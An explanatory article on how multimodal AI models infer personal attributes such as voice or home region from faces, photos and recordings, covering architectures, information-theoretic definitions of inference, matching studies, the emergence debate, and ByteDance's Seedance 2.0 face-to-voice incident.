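# Unintended inference of personal attributes by multimodal AI models

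## How multimodal models learn links between faces, voices, places and bodies

CGTN (2026) reported that in February 2026 Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese video channel Mediastorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, and the model generated a voice closely matching his own. Seedance 2.0 is a multimodal model, which means it takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Such models can sometimes supply a personal attribute (a fact about a particular person) that the input does not openly state. For example, a model may be able to name a homeowner's state from a photograph of their kitchen. Deriving an attribute from a kind of data that does not state it is called cross-modal inference. This ability follows from the models' architecture and training data, and developers do not usually set out to build it.

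### From a recording to an answer

Most chatbots that accept sound or pictures are language models with an extra front end. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The front end converts a recording or picture into the form the network uses for words.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, set out the usual steps for sound. A digital recording is a list of T numbers, one per sample. A window N samples wide slides along the list, moving H samples at a time, and cuts it into

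L = ⌊(T − N) / H⌋ + 1

overlapping slices, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second, with a window of 400 samples and a hop of 160, come to 998 slices. A second network, the encoder, turns the slices into vectors, each of which is simply a list of d numbers. The typed question goes through a conversion of its own and comes out as further vectors of length d, one per token. The system lays the two series end to end in a single sequence Z, and the language model then computes

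P(yᵢ | Z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token yᵢ of the answer, given the sound, the question and whatever part of the answer already exists.

Many systems also have a projector between the encoder and the language model, which maps the encoder's vectors into the space the language model already uses for words. Images are processed in much the same way. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues explain in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) that developers either attach a ready-made image encoder to an existing language model or train one network on both images and text. In both cases, the image becomes vectors in the same sequence as the text.

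The vectors that let a model transcribe a sentence can also carry the speaker's pitch and accent, and the same step that produces a transcript will estimate the speaker's age when given a different prompt. How much of the voice survives depends on a design choice described in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some systems compress sound into a fixed vocabulary of discrete audio tokens, which can discard acoustic detail. Others keep continuous vectors, which preserve more of how a person speaks along with the words. A developer who wants a voice assistant to respond to a worried tone has a good reason to keep that detail, which also includes the speaker's accent.

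The language model also contributes associations it learned from text. An image encoder may detect a sports team's emblem, but the link between the team and a city probably comes from the many pages that mention both.

### Models that generate picture and sound together

A joint audio and video generator produces a scene with a soundtrack rather than answers to questions. According to *OmniVChat* (2026), such systems now include OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni Flash, and several Chinese models besides Seedance.

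ByteDance has published little about the internals of Seedance 2.0. Its technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), describes one unified architecture that accepts text, images, audio and video. TechNode reports in *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) that the model uses a "dual-branch diffusion transformer", the design ByteDance described for the preceding model in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025). The successor, Seedance 2.5, builds on the same joint architecture, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

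*LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) details how a video and audio generator from the company Lightricks works. During training, two separate encoders compress the pictures and the sound of a real clip into latents, which are compact lists of numbers. One audio latent covers about a twenty-fifth of a second. The training procedure mixes random noise into both sets of latents, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise back to the clip. To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise in both tracks and removes it over a series of steps. Decoders then turn the finished latents into video frames and a sound wave.

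LTX-2 has two streams, one with 14 billion parameters for video and one with 5 billion for audio. At every layer, cross-attention lets each stream draw on the current state of the other. HaCohen and colleagues wanted this for film-making, where lips have to follow speech and the echo has to suit the room. Earlier systems often made a silent video and added sound afterwards, or the reverse. LTX-2 instead models the joint distribution p(video, audio | text), which is the probability of each combination of video and audio given a written description.

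A joint distribution implies a conditional one:

p(audio | video, text) = p(video, audio | text) / p(video | text).

When a user supplies a photograph of the main character, a video model that also generates sound has to produce audio that fits, and the face is part of the evidence it uses. ByteDance writes in *Seedance 1.5 pro* that visual cues in a reference image condition the model's audio. If the character speaks, the model has to generate a voice even if the user hasn't asked for a particular one.

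LTX-2 also has a setting that controls how strongly one track influences the other. At each step the prediction M for a stream depends on its own noisy latent x, the text t and the features m of the other stream, and the system adjusts it as follows:

M(x,t,m) + s₁ [M(x,t,m) − M(x,∅,m)] + s₂ [M(x,t,m) − M(x,t,∅)].

The symbol ∅ marks a withheld input. For the audio stream, the last bracket is therefore the difference that the picture makes to the sound, and s₂ multiplies that difference. HaCohen and colleagues set s₂ to 3 and observed that stronger cross-modal guidance improved timing and coherence. They did not test whether it also moves a voice towards what the face suggests, but it would be a little surprising if only the timing changed, because s₂ multiplies both effects.

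### Why paired data teach links that nobody asked for

Each clip in the training set is a pair, a soundtrack together with the pictures it belongs to. The training score improves whenever the network predicts either track better, whatever the improvement rests on. Write H(V) for the uncertainty about a voice and H(V | F) for the uncertainty that remains once the face is known. Then

H(V | F) ≤ H(V),

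with equality only if faces and voices are statistically independent. So if faces carry any information about voices, a network that uses it can reach a better score than one that ignores it, and training pushes in that direction. This is an argument about incentives and not a measurement. A weak link may contribute so little to the score that a given model never picks it up.

Written descriptions add further links. The captions for LTX-2's training clips describe what is on screen, transcribe the dialogue, and identify the speaker, language and accent. The developers wanted good speech from written prompts, but as a side effect, the training data place accents next to the faces and surroundings of the people who have them.

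Models trained to match faces with voices can learn the link between them. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Vclip*, trained a system on noisy audio-visual recordings to judge whether a face and a voice belong together. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a true pair higher than a false one, was 89.63%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A general video generator has a different training target and may learn less of this link. The score also mixes strong cues with weak ones, since a false pair that combines a man's face with a woman's voice is easy to reject.

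Faces carry information about voices partly because hormones shape both. At puberty a surge of androgens, the hormones that include testosterone, lengthens male vocal folds by 60%, as Fouquet, Pisanski and colleagues recount in *Seven and up* (2016). Longer folds vibrate more slowly, which lowers the pitch of the voice. Adult folds average 1.6 cm in men and 1.0 cm in women, according to *Effect of sex hormones on human voice physiology*. Changing hormone levels also reshape the face, and *SNPs Associated With Testosterone Levels Influence Human Facial Morphology* describes the differences between male and female faces as much more pronounced after puberty begins. Because one process changes both, people with longer lower faces are more likely to have deeper voices, and vice versa, even though jaw shape and pitch don't affect each other.

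In *Facial Width-To-Height Ratio (fWHR) Is Not Associated with Adolescent Testosterone Levels*, Hodges-Simeon, Hanson Sobraske and colleagues (2016) measured testosterone from saliva, voice pitch from recordings and facial proportions from photographs in the same 75 boys and young men. The participants were aged 8 to 23 and came from the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. One of the facial proportions was the share of the face's height between the eyebrows and the chin.

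| Pair of measurements | Correlation | Correlation with age held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-face share and testosterone | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Testosterone and voice pitch | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| Lower-face share and voice pitch | −0.57 | −0.17 |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. This facial proportion accounts for about a third of the variation in pitch across the whole sample, but about 3% among people of the same age, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Age explained most of the link, because older boys had both longer jaws and deeper voices. Age is a covariate here, meaning a coarse trait that is related to both the input and the attribute and can explain what looks like a finer inference.

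The face may give a model more than age and sex to predict a voice from, because a model can use the whole face, while Hodges-Simeon and colleagues tested only a handful of ratios. There is also some evidence that face shape and vocal pitch share a cause early in life. Fouquet and colleagues followed the voices of ten men through a British documentary series that filmed them every seven years, and pitch at age seven explained between 37% and 64% of the variation in their adult pitch. They suspect the cause is hormone exposure in early childhood or before birth, which other studies connect with adult face shape. This is a hypothesis, since the study had only ten men and no hormone measurements. Even an excellent estimate of pitch would miss much of what distinguishes a particular man's voice, including his accent and habits of speech.

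Links to places can come from social habits rather than biology. In an example from Tömekçe and colleagues, a dormitory room had the emblem of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, identified the team and inferred that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin. The inference works because people who live near a team are more likely to hang up its emblem, and because text about the team mentions where it plays.

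### From single-purpose classifiers to general models

Software that estimates personal attributes is much older than multimodal models. Author profiling, which estimates a writer's traits from a text, has had a yearly competition since 2013, mostly on age and gender. Computer-vision researchers built systems that labeled the sex, age or clothing of pedestrians, and speech researchers did similar work on voices. All these systems needed a labeled data set for each attribute, and a classifier trained to estimate age could not estimate income. The cost of labeling limited which attributes anyone could infer and whose attributes they could infer.

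Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that general language models had made it much cheaper to infer personal attributes from text. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labeled eight attributes by hand, including location, income and place of birth. They then asked nine models to infer these attributes from the comments alone. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelers. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

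The models did this zero-shot, meaning without examples of the task or special training for it. Even so, GPT-4 beat every earlier method on the 2018 edition of the profiling competition. Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the profiles and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. Memorization can expose only people in the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences about anyone whose words a user pastes in. The labels behind the 85% figure came from people reading the same profiles, so the test covered attributes that a patient human could find and measured agreement with that human's reading.

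In 2024, Tömekçe and colleagues extended tests of personal attribute inference to images. They gathered Reddit pictures that mostly showed no people, labeled them by eye, and kept a label only if nothing in the poster's comments contradicted it. The best of seven models got 77.6% of the attributes right. More capable models were more accurate, and the models tested are now several generations old.

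Wang and colleagues later tested 13 audio language models on more than 22,000 clips of real speakers, without training any of them to infer personal traits. The open-source models identified the speaker's gender correctly 93% of the time on average, but gender is an easy case because pitch alone provides most of the information needed. The researchers' explanation for the broader ability is that the models learned correlations between voices and traits during pre-training on huge and varied collections of sound.

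They also counted refusals, or replies in which a model declined to answer. A model that refuses every question gets the same accuracy as one that cannot infer the answers, so a low score is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. Refusal also works poorly for joint generators because nobody asks them about the voice, so the developer can only block the whole request or let the soundtrack through.

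Whether a restriction lasts depends on who holds the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot enforce restrictions added after release. LTX-2 is open-weight, as is the generator in *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026), which has 7 billion parameters and runs on the user's own hardware. ByteDance has not released the weights of Seedance 2.5. When a model stays on a company's servers, outsiders learn about its risks mostly from the system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The tests with the most influence on release are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm.

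## What counts as an unintended inference

Suppose a user gives a multimodal model a short recording of a stranger and asks where the speaker grew up. The model correctly answers Glasgow. It could have reached that answer in at least four ways, only one of which is inference.

| Route | Where "Glasgow" comes from | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The speaker mentions it, or the file's metadata names the city | Give the model only the transcript, or strip the metadata |
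| Recognition | The speaker is a known broadcaster, and the model retrieves facts from its training data | Test on people who are absent from the training data |
| Inference | The speaker's voice, for example the accent | Compare people who match on covariates such as age and sex |
| Guess | Most speakers of English with this kind of question come from there, or the model always gives this answer | Give the model a blank recording |

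### How the controls work

In the transcript-only control, the tester gives the model a typed transcript without the audio. If the model still answers Glasgow, the words alone were enough, but the speaker may have only implied the fact rather than stated it. In Staab and colleagues' example, GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne from the phrase "hook turn", though the commuter never named the city. The control therefore separates what the voice adds from what the words add, but someone still has to read the transcript to tell whether the fact was stated or inferred. With photographs, the tester can easily delete the metadata, but a street sign or name badge in the picture also discloses information, so the tester has to cover it or drop the picture.

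Recognition is harder to exclude. Wen, Al Ismail and colleagues (2018), in *Disjoint Mapping Network for Cross-modal Matching of Voices and Faces*, trained their system from scratch, so they could keep the 189 people in the test out of the training set. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *On Learning Associations of Faces and Voices*, tested human participants, who may already know what a celebrity sounds like, so they collected recordings of 181 ordinary people through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. If a commercial chatbot's training data are secret, outsiders can't check whether the people in a test were included. New recordings of private individuals are probably the best substitute for that check, but even then testers can conclude only that recognition is unlikely.

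A guess reflects how common an attribute is, not the evidence in the input, and it can still often be right. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) studied attacks that try to fill in a missing field of a census record, such as race, with help from a model trained on similar records. Always answering with the most common race was right 78% of the time. Three of the four attacks they compared did worse, and two of those were right only 6% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the most common answer is correct.

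A blank input, such as a gray rectangle or a silent recording, measures guessing directly because any answer must come from the model's expectations. But a model that declines to answer about a blank picture may still guess when it gets a real one, so the blank score can understate guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds two conditions, a wrong picture of the same kind as the right one and a picture from an unrelated field. If a model gives the same confident answer about the wrong person's photograph, it probably wasn't using the photograph. The paper also describes Mirage Probes, a method that compares the model's answers with and without the image. It treats a confident answer as groundless if the two texts have a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts.

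### Information beyond the covariates

Matching on covariates needs a more exact statement of what an inference is. Let A be the attribute, X the input and C the covariates, such as the person's age and sex. The input supports an inference about the attribute beyond the covariates if

I(A; X | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | C, X) > 0.

Here H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the attribute for someone who knows only the covariates, and H(A | C, X) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also has the photograph or recording. The difference, called conditional mutual information, is the average amount of information the input adds about the attribute. It is zero only if the input and the attribute are unrelated among people who share the same covariates.

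In a country where half the people of every age and sex grew up in the north and half in the south, knowing a speaker's age and sex leaves one bit of uncertainty about their region, as much as a fair coin toss. If the accent in a recording shifts the odds to 80:20 in favor of either region, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the recording adds 0.28 bits of information.

The formula separates inference from guessing, because a guess does not depend on X, but it does not separate inference from disclosure or recognition. A name badge provides a lot of information about a person's name beyond what their age and sex provide, and so does a famous face. The tester therefore has to remove badges and famous people from the test data before measuring inference.

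Mutual information also describes the data and not what a particular model can do with them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with an encrypted document. It has exactly as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version, although nobody can use that information without the key. They work instead with "V-information", which allows only predictors from some family V, for instance all linear classifiers. In the notation used here,

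I_V(X → A | C) = H_V(A | C) − H_V(A | C, X),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any predictor in the family can reach. To estimate it, a researcher trains one predictor on the covariates alone and another on the covariates together with the input, and subtracts the covariate-only score from the combined one.

A common shortcut is to compare a predictor that has only the input with one that has only the covariates, but this can mislead. A system might infer a person's regional background well and their sex badly, and so perform worse than the covariate-only predictor even though it has found something new. Hewitt and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they measured how much the top layer of ELMo, an early language model, adds about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself. The shortcut gave 0.16 bits, and the conditional method gave 0.20.

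### Matching a voice to one of two faces

A simple matching test shows how much a single covariate can explain. The system receives a voice and two faces, one of which belongs to the speaker, and has to pick the right face. Picking at random is right 50% of the time. Now suppose that the system can tell everyone's sex without error but nothing else, and that half the people in the test are men. In half of the trials the two faces differ in sex, and the system is always right. In the other half both faces have the speaker's sex, and it has to toss a coin. Its expected score is

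0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A system can score 75% using the speaker's sex alone, so that score does not by itself show that it can infer what a person's face looks like from their voice.

Wen and colleagues derived this figure and extended it to systems that sometimes get the sex wrong. With an error rate of e_f for faces and e_v for voices, both below one half, the expected accuracy is

0.75 − 0.5 (e_f + e_v − 2 e_f e_v).

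With N faces, perfect knowledge of sex gives an accuracy of (2 − 0.5^(N−1)) / N. For ten faces that is about 20%, twice the chance rate.

They then trained several versions of one network on recordings and photographs of celebrities. The network converts each face and each voice separately into a vector, and a shared classifier predicts a label from either vector. One version learned only from gender labels, another only from nationality labels, and a third from identity, meaning which of the 924 people in the training set a picture or recording belonged to. In the test, the network picked the face whose vector was most similar to the voice's. The scores below are percentages of correct picks.

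| Labels used in training | Any wrong face | Wrong face of the same gender | Wrong face of the same gender and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.9 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Nationality | 57.5 | 55.3 | 52.0 |
| Identity | 83.5 | 70.9 | 69.9 |

The gender-trained network misjudged the gender of about 2.5% of voices and 0.8% of faces. For those error rates the formula predicts a score of 73.4%, close to the 72.9% that Wen and colleagues measured. When both faces had the same gender, the score fell to chance, so the network's matching relied entirely on gender. The identity-trained network also lost more than 12 points, but it still scored 70.9%, about 21 points above chance. With gender held constant, the voice therefore carried at least 0.13 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which of the two faces was the right one.

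It is less clear what those 21 points consist of. Wen and colleagues did not match the faces on age, although they note that pairing older-looking faces with older-sounding voices would be enough to beat chance. They warn that untested covariates may explain results that remain after matching. Matching on nationality as well made little difference, but nearly 65% of the people in the data were American, so both people would be American in about four out of ten random pairs anyway.

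Kim and colleagues tested people instead of a network and matched the faces more closely. Each participant listened to a ten-second recording of a stranger and chose which of two photographs showed the speaker. They were right 71.4% of the time when the two faces shared a gender, and 65.0% when they also shared an ethnicity. In the strictest condition, all the speakers were white, in their twenties and native speakers of English, and accuracy dropped to 58.4%. That was still reliably better than chance, as were the results for 34 of the 42 people pictured. Kim and colleagues caution against comparing human and machine scores directly, because the recordings differ, but the decline suggests that the network's 70.9% would probably fall further if its faces were also matched on age.

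### Inference through a covariate

If matching on age and sex removes the whole effect, then the model has estimated a man's age and sex from his photograph and produced a voice typical of men of that age. Opinions differ on whether it has inferred anything about him as an individual.

Specialists in differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, have reason not to count every inference about a person as a privacy violation. In 2021 a group of them responded to a working paper on US census data with *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that if the test is whether an observer knows more about someone after a data release than before, then any discovery is a violation, including the discovery that smoking causes cancer. A person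 who reads about that discovery learns something about every smoker they know, but it would be odd to say the researchers exposed those smokers.

Jayaraman and Evans reply that knowledge of a population is harmless in this way only if the other party already has it. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argued that a population-level inference is a privacy risk if it leads to a more accurate inference about an individual, whether or not that individual's data helped train the model. Their own experiment supports this. An attacker tried to pick out the Hispanic people in a set of Texas records. With 5,000 sample records to learn from, the attacker's 100 most confident picks were right 62% of the time without a trained model and 64% with full access to one. With only 50 sample records, access to the model raised the figure from 24% to 50%, because the model supplied statistics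 that the attacker lacked.

These were classifiers for tables of data, and the attacker could inspect individual neurons, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do. But chatbot users can just ask the model, and most of them probably know less about the population than an attacker with 5,000 records. For example, few people could say which accents go with which towns in a country they have never visited.

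Part of the disagreement goes away once the information is split into two parts. If the covariates can be read from the input itself, then

I(A; X) = I(A; C) + I(A; X | C).

The left side is everything the photograph reveals about the voice. On the right, I(A; C) is the part explained by age and sex, and I(A; X | C) is the part they don't explain. The claim that a model can read an individual voice from a face is about I(A; X | C), and only a matched test can support it. A person who objects that a model revealed something true about them to a stranger is objecting to the whole sum, because the model also had to estimate their age and sex from their face.

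The contents of C therefore depend on who receives the answer. A colleague already knows roughly how old the person is, so an inference based on age adds nothing. The same inference may be new to a stranger who has only a blurry photograph or a voice message. If the model used only the age and sex that the user typed into the prompt, the photograph contributed no information and the answer is closer to an informed guess.

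A model that infers only broad traits may still produce a description that fits one person. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite a well-known finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, though each of these facts alone describes thousands of people.

On balance, inferring an attribute through a covariate such as age or sex is still inference about a person, provided that the model had to get the covariate from the input. This kind of inference is also the most likely to be wrong about people who are unusual for their age and sex, because it gives the same answer for everyone in the group.

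### Who did not intend it

At least three parties can have intentions about a model's answer. The person it concerns may not have meant to reveal the attribute, the user may not have asked for it, and the developer may not have set out to build the ability to infer it. The same inference can be intended by one of these parties and unintended by another.

When Pan Tianhong uploaded his photograph to Seedance 2.0, he was both the user and the person depicted, and in neither role did he intend the model to produce a matching voice. ByteDance deliberately built the feature so that the picture would shape the sound, but it apparently did not want this result, and it suspended the feature when the voices turned out to be too personal.

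*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a study of large general-purpose models, describes behavior of this kind as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed" and connects it with anxiety about unanticipated consequences. But a developer can anticipate an ability without having deliberately built it. For example, a developer might train a model for general use, discover in testing that it estimates people's income from their living rooms, and release it anyway. The inference is then harder to call "unintended," because the developer knowingly released a model that makes it.

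An inference can be unintended even when the user asks for it. For example, someone might upload a picture of a former partner's new apartment and ask which town it is in. The user intends the inference, but the former partner does not, and the developer may even prohibit the request. If "unintended" meant only that the user had not asked, the definition would leave out this case, which is probably among the most dangerous.

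The opposite problem arises when a doctor runs a program over a patient's eye scan to look for disease, and the report adds that the patient is probably a smoker, which nobody asked about. The patient didn't mean to reveal that they smoke, but they didn't mean to reveal the disease either, and may not have known they had it. The difference lies in the purpose of the scan. The patient agreed to a search for eye disease and wanted to know whatever that search found. So a person's intention has to include their purpose in sharing the input, as well as the facts they had in mind when they shared it.

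Even in this case, there is some doubt about whether the inference is unintended. A doctor could reasonably say that smoking matters to the treatment and that patients expect their doctors to use what they notice. The judgment might be different if the same report went to an insurer. If the program adjusts the patient's risk score for smoking without mentioning it, this is silent inference, and neither the doctor nor the patient sees anything they could object to.

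A model can infer an attribute of someone who does not appear in the input. For example, a photo of the view from a window may reveal where the photographer lives, even though it shows nobody. The relevant person is therefore the one whose attribute the model infers.

When a website checks a customer's age from a selfie, the customer, the website and the developer all want the estimate, so this cross-modal inference is not unintended in any sense. If the same software also returned the customer's likely ethnicity, that inference would be unintended for the customer and perhaps for the website, but the developer might have added it as a feature.

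The intention of the person whose attributes are inferred seems most important for judging harm, since that person bears the consequences. The user's intention matters more for choosing a safeguard, since refusals work only against direct questions about those attributes.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call abilities that nobody built "emergent", but the word has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that some studies use it for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, while others use it for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained for.

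Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, give a clear example of an ability without training. Their system converts images, text, sound and three other kinds of data into vectors in one shared space. The training data were pairs that always included an image or video, such as pictures with captions and videos with their soundtracks. For the vector q of an image and the vector k of its partner, training minimizes

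L = −log [ exp(q·k/τ) / ( exp(q·k/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ) ) ],

where the kⱼ are the vectors of unrelated items and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. This pulls partners together and pushes unrelated items apart. The word "dog" and the sound of barking both end up close to pictures of dogs, and therefore close to each other.

The system never trained on sound paired with text, but it assigned 66.9% of the clips in a standard sound collection to the right one of 50 written categories, compared with 2.75% for random answers. AudioCLIP, which had trained on sound with text labels, scored 68.6%, and the best specialist classifier scored 97%.

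A developer who removed every clip that shows a speaker's face might still not remove the link between faces and voices, because both could remain connected to a third kind of data, such as written descriptions of people. This is an extrapolation, since Girdhar and colleagues tested everyday sounds and scenes rather than personal attributes, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

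The other meaning of "emergent" became popular through a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes that paper's definition as the one academic papers use most. An ability is emergent in this sense if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. In one of the survey's examples, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the ability to infer things about people emerged in this way, tests on current models would give little warning of what later models could infer.

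In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0.

If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens that counts only when all of them are right has an accuracy of roughly p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the same improvement in the model, with p going from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, raises accuracy increasingly steeply, from 3% to 17% to 59%, but lowers the expected number of wrong tokens evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

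*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes the point. A pass-or-fail test measures P(Z > τ), the probability that an underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ, and this probability can change sharply even when the distribution of Z shifts smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models were already doing slightly better than chance. They then deliberately produced a similar jump in networks that reconstruct images. The networks' error fell smoothly as they grew, but an "ability" appeared abruptly when the researchers counted only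 images whose error was below a chosen cutoff. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities are artifacts of the analysis, but did not rule out that emergent abilities could exist.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often care about exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. Wei also noted that smooth metrics had not yet allowed anyone to predict when exact accuracy would rise sharply. Berti and colleagues also criticize the token count. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the sum is off by 7,000.

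Other researchers found jumps that remain under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and compared their results with their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. On four of twelve benchmarks, the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of those four benchmarks consist of exam questions, and on these the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern. The Brier score, another continuous measure, started to fall earlier, though Du and colleagues note that a lower Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

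Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They took a small language model, reset its final layers in 80 different random ways, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above 25%, the chance score on a four-option question. The split remained under a continuous measure of loss. In related experiments with small models trained from scratch, the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped. So a jump can be real for a particular model even though the *probability* of success changes smoothly. A developer who has tested one training run can't be sure that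 another run of the same size and recipe would behave the same way.

The debate is almost entirely about text. Berti and colleagues leave multimodal models out of their survey, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no abrupt transitions in vision models when they wrote. Good evidence shows that models infer personal attributes without being trained to, but these studies give no direct evidence that the ability arrives suddenly. The ability to recognize particular people may arrive more suddenly. Berti and colleagues summarize experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorized almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. A modest change in a model's size or training mixture might therefore greatly change how many private people it can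 recognize.

Gradual progress can have sudden consequences. A generated voice may get slightly closer to the real one with every new model, yet go from fooling nobody to fooling the person's family in a single release. A developer who records only whether the voice fools people will see a sudden jump, but also measuring how similar it is gives them some chance of anticipating the change.

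## Inferring a voice from a face

ByteDance opened its AI video model Seedance 2.0 to testers on Jimeng, its Chinese platform for AI video, on February 7, 2026. Pan Tianhong, whose channel Mediastorm has tens of millions of followers on the video site Bilibili, posted his review on February 9, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026). He gave the model a photograph of himself, and within seconds it produced a digital version of him that spoke in what sounded like his own voice. RealTime Mandarin's *Seedance 2.0 release causes anxiety in China's film industry and beyond* describes the speaking style and facial expressions as identical too.

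CGTN quotes Pan as saying that he uploaded only a photo of his face and typed nothing, while RealTime Mandarin mentions a simple prompt as well. According to both, he supplied no recording of his voice.

The review also featured Mediastorm's offices. According to a Chinese description quoted by RealTime Mandarin, the picture showed only the front of the building, but the generated camera movement went around to the back and showed the car park as it really looks. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports instead that the model recreated his office and a rear view of his body. Sixth Tone may have misunderstood the shot of the building, but in either version the model added something it could not have worked out from his face.

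ByteDance restricted the model within days. According to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026), a staff member told a creators' chat group that Seedance 2.0 would not, for now, accept material showing real people as its main reference. TechNode reports that Jimeng and ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao added a live check requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. Sixth Tone also reports a block on celebrities' faces. The official launch followed on February 12.

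Asia Society's *China 5* links the suspension to the voice incident. RealTime Mandarin considers that link unproven, and the staff member mentioned only feedback from testers.

These measures limit what people can upload, but they don't remove anything the model has learned. DeepLearning.AI notes in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* that ByteDance's video editor CapCut offers a version that rejects pictures with real faces. Cheng, however, reports in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race* that from April 2026 companies could buy a version that supports licensed likenesses of real people if they signed a yearly contract worth at least 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

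### Inference or recognition

The model may have derived Pan's voice from the structure of his face, or it may have trained on his videos and recognized him. A video generator can recognize someone in this sense without producing a name.

Under both readings, the model uses the same learned approximation of p(voice | face), the probability of each possible voice given a face. If the training data contain hundreds of clips of one man, almost every clip with a face like his also has his voice, and the distribution has a narrow peak at that voice. For a man who isn't in the data, the most similar clips show many people who look somewhat like him, so the distribution spreads over all their voices. A single successful clip isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

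The building is the best evidence for recognition. If the model learned the appearance of the back of Mediastorm's offices from the channel's videos, it could have learned the founder's voice from them too. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the details matched, because many office buildings have a car park behind them and a model could generate one without having seen the building. The reported match in speaking style also favors recognition, since a person's pace and phrasing are mostly habits. Pan concluded that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on his company's videos.

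ByteDance has not said whether it did. Its technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, consists mostly of evaluations and has no section on training data, and DeepLearning.AI lists the data as undisclosed. The most specific account, reported by Cheng, comes from unnamed people who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the team used almost no data from Douyin, ByteDance's own short-video app, and bought large amounts of film and television instead. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't settle the question, because Mediastorm also publishes on Bilibili, which ByteDance does not own.

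Luck may also have contributed. Many people tried the model that weekend, and only a matching voice was newsworthy. A generator that gives every man a typical voice for his age will sometimes come close to his real voice. The match in speaking style makes pure luck less likely, but nobody has published a measurement of how similar the two voices were.

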